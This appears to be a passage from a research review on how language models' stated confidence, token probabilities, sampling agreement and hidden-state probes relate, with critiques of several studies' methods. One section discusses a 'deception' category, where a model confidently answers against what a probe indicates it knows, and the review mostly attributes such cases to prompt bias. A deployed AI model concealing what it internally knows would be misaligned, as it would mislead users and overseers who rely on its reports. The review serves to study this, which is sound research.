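| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

They defined three categories of disagreement.

| Category | Query | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Confidently wrong | Unsure |
| "Deception" | Confidently wrong | Confidently right |
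| Heterogeneity | More accurate on some questions | More accurate on others |

The paper puts "deception" in quotation marks because the category does not require intent to deceive. On BoolQ and SciQ, the query and the probe rarely contradicted each other confidently, and the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a substantial number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset.

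A simpler explanation for CREAK is that the prompt may have made models favour "true" whatever the claim. A model with that bias would confidently contradict a good probe on many false claims without concealing anything. It would also be right about half the time on an even mix of true and false claims, as the queries were. Something similar may have happened on BoolQ, where about 62% of the answers are "yes" and both models scored exactly 61.8%. Liu and colleagues think that better prompts probably exist, especially for CREAK.

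Combining the signals helped in four of the six cases, so the query contained some information that the probe lacked. The gains on SciQ were 0.9 and 1.9 points, smaller than the probe's leads over the query of 2.7 and 4.5 points, though Liu and colleagues call them nearly as large. They also infer that the hidden states must encode some of the information non-linearly, since a linear probe missed it. A simpler possible explanation is that the query's probabilities come from the hidden state before the answer, while the probe uses the state after it.

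The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its own answers scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ. Much of the apparent hidden knowledge in the original model may therefore be the improvement any method gets from labelled data. Liu and colleagues conclude that most disagreements arise because the probe and the model reach their predictions in different ways, and that few look like an intent to produce false output.

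The categories remain useful, but their frequencies in this study don't indicate how common they are in current models. The study used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which had no chat training. It compared a probe with a token score, so it did not test stated confidence. It also used only linear probes and one prompt per experiment, and changing either could move many cases into a different category.

### A probe that detects corrupted reasoning

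A more recent study shows how signals can disagree because they concern different events. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They made corrupted versions by replacing the model's answer to an earlier step with a wrong value, such as one off by one or ten times too large. They trained probes to tell clean from corrupted contexts in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of which they tested with and without reasoning.

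The probes detected the corruption with an AUROC between 0.985 and 0.997, while the best measure based on token probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69. Without reasoning, the models never hedged in their replies. When the researchers asked for a confidence rating, the models used only two values, and answers with either value were wrong about equally often. (The paper gives no figures for these error rates.)

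Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing but not saying. But the probe was meant to detect a wrong number in the context, whereas a confidence rating concerns the final answer. The same probes could not predict whether the inserted error would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. Without reasoning, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so most of their failures had other causes. When the researchers had the models redo the corrupted step, the share of problems the probes flagged fell from 96%–100% to 32%–39%, but accuracy did not improve.

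The probes may also have detected something fairly superficial. A probe on the average of the input token embeddings, which reflects only which tokens are in the text, had an AUROC of about 0.91. The problems came from twelve templates with fixed sets of numbers, so wrong values may have been easy to recognize. The probes did transfer to types of error that were missing from their training data, with an AUROC of at least 0.916, but the templates were the same. Comparing the probes with a classifier that receives only the text would show how much the hidden states add.

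With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on corrupted problems fell from 27.9% to 1.2%, while the probe worked as well as before. This drop in accuracy looks like a measurement fault. The replies averaged only about 90 tokens, very short for a reasoning model, so many may have hit a length limit before reaching an answer.

The ratings still failed as a guide to the final answers, because the two values had equal error rates and so gave no information about which answers were wrong. But this is a problem of spread and discrimination, and it would exist even if the models had no internal record of the corruption.

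### Errors that one signal misses

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, classifies wrong answers by the signals that could catch them. The name comes from the initials of the four categories.

| Category | Sampling agreement | Token score | Which signal can catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Low | High | Sampling agreement |
| Entrenched | High | High | Neither |
| Confabulation | Low | Low | Both |
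| Knotted | High | Low | Token score |

A separate model acting as a judge could catch all four kinds, provided it doesn't share the mistake.

Chauhan uses "confabulation" for answers where the model's outputs look uncertain. This is almost the opposite of its meaning in Liu and colleagues' paper, where the outputs are confident but the probe indicates uncertainty. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word for errors that come from missing or inaccessible knowledge. Results about "confabulation" from these papers can't be combined without checking the definitions.

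Drift and Knotted errors often suggest that the signals measure different things. When a model answers directly at a temperature of 1, sampling reproduces its token probabilities, so sample agreement and the token score can conflict only if their targets differ, as when one covers an answer's meaning and the other its exact wording. After a reasoning trace, the token score can be high even when agreement is low, because the score reflects only that trace.

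Chauhan tested the classification on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 500 questions from each of four datasets. Each signal's cutoff was the value that best separated right from wrong answers. Questions about obscure people and things were expected to fall mostly under Confabulation, which was the largest category in all three models, at 38% to 50%. Questions about well-known ones mostly fell in the Entrenched category, as predicted, but that count included right answers, which also tend to have high agreement and high token scores.

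On questions that nobody can answer, Chauhan expected Entrenched errors and found shares of 62% for Llama, 72% for GPT-4o and 71% for Gemini. The GPT-4o and Gemini figures are not evidence that those models repeated their answers, because their agreement was measured by exact match, which gave 0 on every question. The cutoff then placed every answer in the high-agreement half. Chauhan acknowledges that this makes the Knotted share an artefact, but the Entrenched share comes from the same constant score.

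The models made up confident answers to 88% to 93% of the unanswerable questions, and no signal from the outputs separated these answers well from appropriate replies. GPT-4o's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.675 on TriviaQA but 0.331 on these questions, which is worse than chance. One possible reason is that the right response is to decline, and a refusal contains no claim whose truth P(True) could measure.

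Hidden states helped only slightly. A probe trained on Llama's TriviaQA answers had an AUROC on the unanswerable questions of about 0.43 using the last layer and 0.63 using layer 8. Of the four layers tested, only layer 8 remained above chance after a correction for multiple tests. Even that result is uncertain, because only 36 of Llama's 500 replies counted as correct.

### A lossy report or a report of something else

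If a difference survives the first four checks, there are two main ways to interpret the stated number. It may be a coarse, noisy version of the model's internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Cacioli takes this view in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* and calls uninformative ratings a readout failure. Alternatively, the number may largely reflect something else, such as the model's readiness to commit to an answer, as Kumaran proposes.

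A simple model covers both views. Let $k$ be the internal estimate, $z$ some other influence, $\varepsilon$ noise and $s$ the stated confidence:

$$s=a\,k+b\,z+\varepsilon$$

$b$ is zero on the lossy-report view and large compared with $a$ on the other. Either way, a probe trained on correctness should predict errors better than $s$ does, so the usual finding that probes beat stated confidence doesn't distinguish the two views. The part of $s$ that $k$ doesn't explain is more informative. If it is only noise, it should change when the researcher asks again and predict nothing, but if it reflects $z$, it should recur and predict behaviour related to $z$. But researchers can only estimate $k$, and a poor estimate leaves some of $k$ in the remainder.

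Several results show that information about correctness is available when the model gives its rating. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) trained probes on the tokens between the answer and the confidence value. From the middle layers onward, the probes could distinguish right from wrong answers among those the model went on to mark as confident. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence already did better than chance at matching the uncertainty in its answer probabilities from a separate run.

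*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report a measured internal quantity. The researchers estimated how strongly Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B represented each of two competing answers. To do this, they inserted hidden states into a neutral prompt and checked whether the model then wrote about that answer. After seeing 30 labelled examples, the models classified the strength as low, medium or high on new questions. On factual questions they were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

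The wording of the prompts may explain some of that success. A false claim attributed to an encyclopedia produced a stronger representation than one attributed to Reddit, and the model could have based its reports on the attribution it saw. Yalon and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by keeping the text the same and injecting a hidden state that represented the false answer. The share of "high" reports for that answer in Gemma rose from 17% to 47%. Such reports can therefore depend on internal states, at least when the model has been given examples of what to report. But how strongly a model represents an answer is different from how confident it is that the answer is right.

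Some evidence for the other view comes from a small model trained only on Classical Chinese. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) found that the model distinguished familiar from unfamiliar material internally, yet phrases such as "not known" appeared in 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of its replies to familiar ones. The paper attributes this to the rhetorical conventions of the training texts. The model was not trained as an assistant or taught to use such phrases as ratings, so the result applies less directly to chat models. For chat models, Kim and Kang's finding that the wording of an answer affects its rating is stronger evidence.

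Together, these results favour a mixture, with both $a$ and $b$ above zero. The balance probably varies between models and prompts. Training the model to state a better confidence value is one way to change it.

### Training the signals to agree

Researchers have used several targets for such training. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score to train stated confidence on whether the answer was correct. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) uses the share of the model's own sampled answers that were correct as the target. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* trains expressed uncertainty to match the model's intrinsic confidence.

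Cacioli preregistered a plan to train Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence was at the top of the scale on 97.7% of trivia questions. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and Cacioli converted the number of right answers into a target confidence between 5% and 95%. Cacioli planned to keep only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers.

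This filter removed nearly all the low targets. The model had answered 963 questions correctly in all ten attempts, 729 in none, and only 308 in some. Most of the remaining 1,107 questions had a target of 95%, and the model learned to state 95% regardless of the question. The result counted as a failure under the registered rule.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan, and added a control with the same targets shuffled among the questions.

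| Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 new trivia questions | AUROC of stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2% |
| Trained with the filter | 0.509 | 49.6% |
| Trained without the filter | 0.774 | 49.7% |
| Shuffled targets | 0.501 | not reported |

The improvement needs replication, but the shuffled control shows that it came from the content of the targets. The model had learned to give one of two ratings, 95% or 5%. Answers rated 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and answers rated 5% were right 22.3% of the time. The ratings therefore separated the answers well, but each was off by 17 to 18 points. A probe on the original model's hidden states had reached an AUROC of 0.805 at the last layer and 0.837 at a middle layer.

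Cacioli describes the training as distilling self-consistency, and compares the result with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples. That figure is not a fair standard because the ten-sample score counts *correct* answers, so it is close to being the correctness label. Computing it requires reference answers, which sampling agreement does not need.

The trained model also seemed to improve on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. A change in reply format is a more likely cause than a gain in knowledge, since a model could not plausibly learn that much from rating trivia answers. The models replied in different formats, which required different parsing programs, and only 66 of the control's 498 replies were readable.

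Reinforcement learning has a similar problem with missing low ratings. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this training depends on the ratings the model produces. If the model almost never gives a low rating, the training has few chances to reward one. To solve this, the paper first broadens the range of ratings through ordinary fine-tuning.

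*Making LLMs Say What They Know* fine-tunes eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using targets from a probe. It uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Before training, the models' average stated confidence was 95% to 99%, while probes in seven of the eight had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88. After training, the confidence ratings of models with up to 32 billion parameters recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version of the method closed 66% of the gap, but only when the researchers used the probabilities of the confidence tokens instead of the written number.

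The paper interprets the original failure as a routing problem, in which information about correctness doesn't reach the token where the model states its confidence. Swapping activations at that token transferred the effect of training in about 90% of cases, while swaps in the middle of the question had no effect. These results show where the training takes effect, but they don't show that the model had a faulty route before training, since training could have built a new one.

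### Why the trained agreement no longer counts as evidence

Suppose a model answers 80% of history questions and 40% of film questions correctly, and a probe that has learned only to recognize the topic scores every history answer 0.8 and every film answer 0.4. After fine-tuning on these scores, the model states the same numbers. The two signals have a correlation of 1 and both are perfectly calibrated, but neither separates right film answers from wrong ones. The same training could have made stated confidence agree with a probe that measured only question length.

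Once a model has been trained to make its stated confidence match a probe, agreement between the two mainly shows that the training worked, whereas before training it would have been a finding about the model. A second probe trained on the same labels is not an independent check, because it is likely to share the first probe's shortcuts. Researchers instead need a measure that played no part in setting the training targets.

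| Training target | What the training has used up | What can still serve as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of answers | Good scores on similar questions | New subjects, a second grading rule, answer-or-pass decisions |
| Sampling agreement | Faithfulness scores based on samples | Correctness labels, P(True), decisions |
| Probe outputs | Agreement with that probe or a similar one | Sampling agreement, correctness labels on new datasets, decisions |

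*Making LLMs Say What They Know* tests its trained ratings against new labels from two datasets outside the three in its main evaluation. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.757 on Natural Questions and 0.834 on PopQA. These results are better evidence than the match with the probe, although both datasets consist of factual questions, like TriviaQA. Comparing answers to the same question, or to questions on the same topic, would show whether the ratings reflect more than how easy the subject is.

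Testing on a new task can show whether training improved the model's use of its uncertainty or only its ratings. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* compares stated confidence with the answer probabilities from a separate run, and uses a game in which the model decides whether to answer or delegate. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) evaluate fine-tuned models on two confidence tasks and check whether improvements carry over to other tasks and subjects. A held-out signal will correlate somewhat with stated confidence just because both vary with difficulty, so the relevant comparison is with the model before training and with one trained on shuffled targets.

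Researchers also have to keep the answers fixed, because training on confidence can change them. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points in Cacioli's second experiment, and the activation swaps in *Making LLMs Say What They Know* changed 17% of the answers. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* applied its training loss only to the confidence score, yet the model began to write longer replies and check its work when its confidence was low. A higher AUROC after training may mean that the model rates its answers better or that it now gives answers that are easier to rate. To separate the two, researchers can have both the original and the trained model rate the original model's answers, labeled right or wrong.

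As a stricter test, *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) trains a LoRA adapter to produce confidence ratings, then attaches it to other checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different points in training), where the model's knowledge differs. The ratings should track these differences if the adapter uses the model's current state, but become less accurate if it has only memorized which kinds of question the first checkpoint got wrong. The researchers found that successful transfer depended on computing the rating with each checkpoint's own output matrix instead of a separately trained one.
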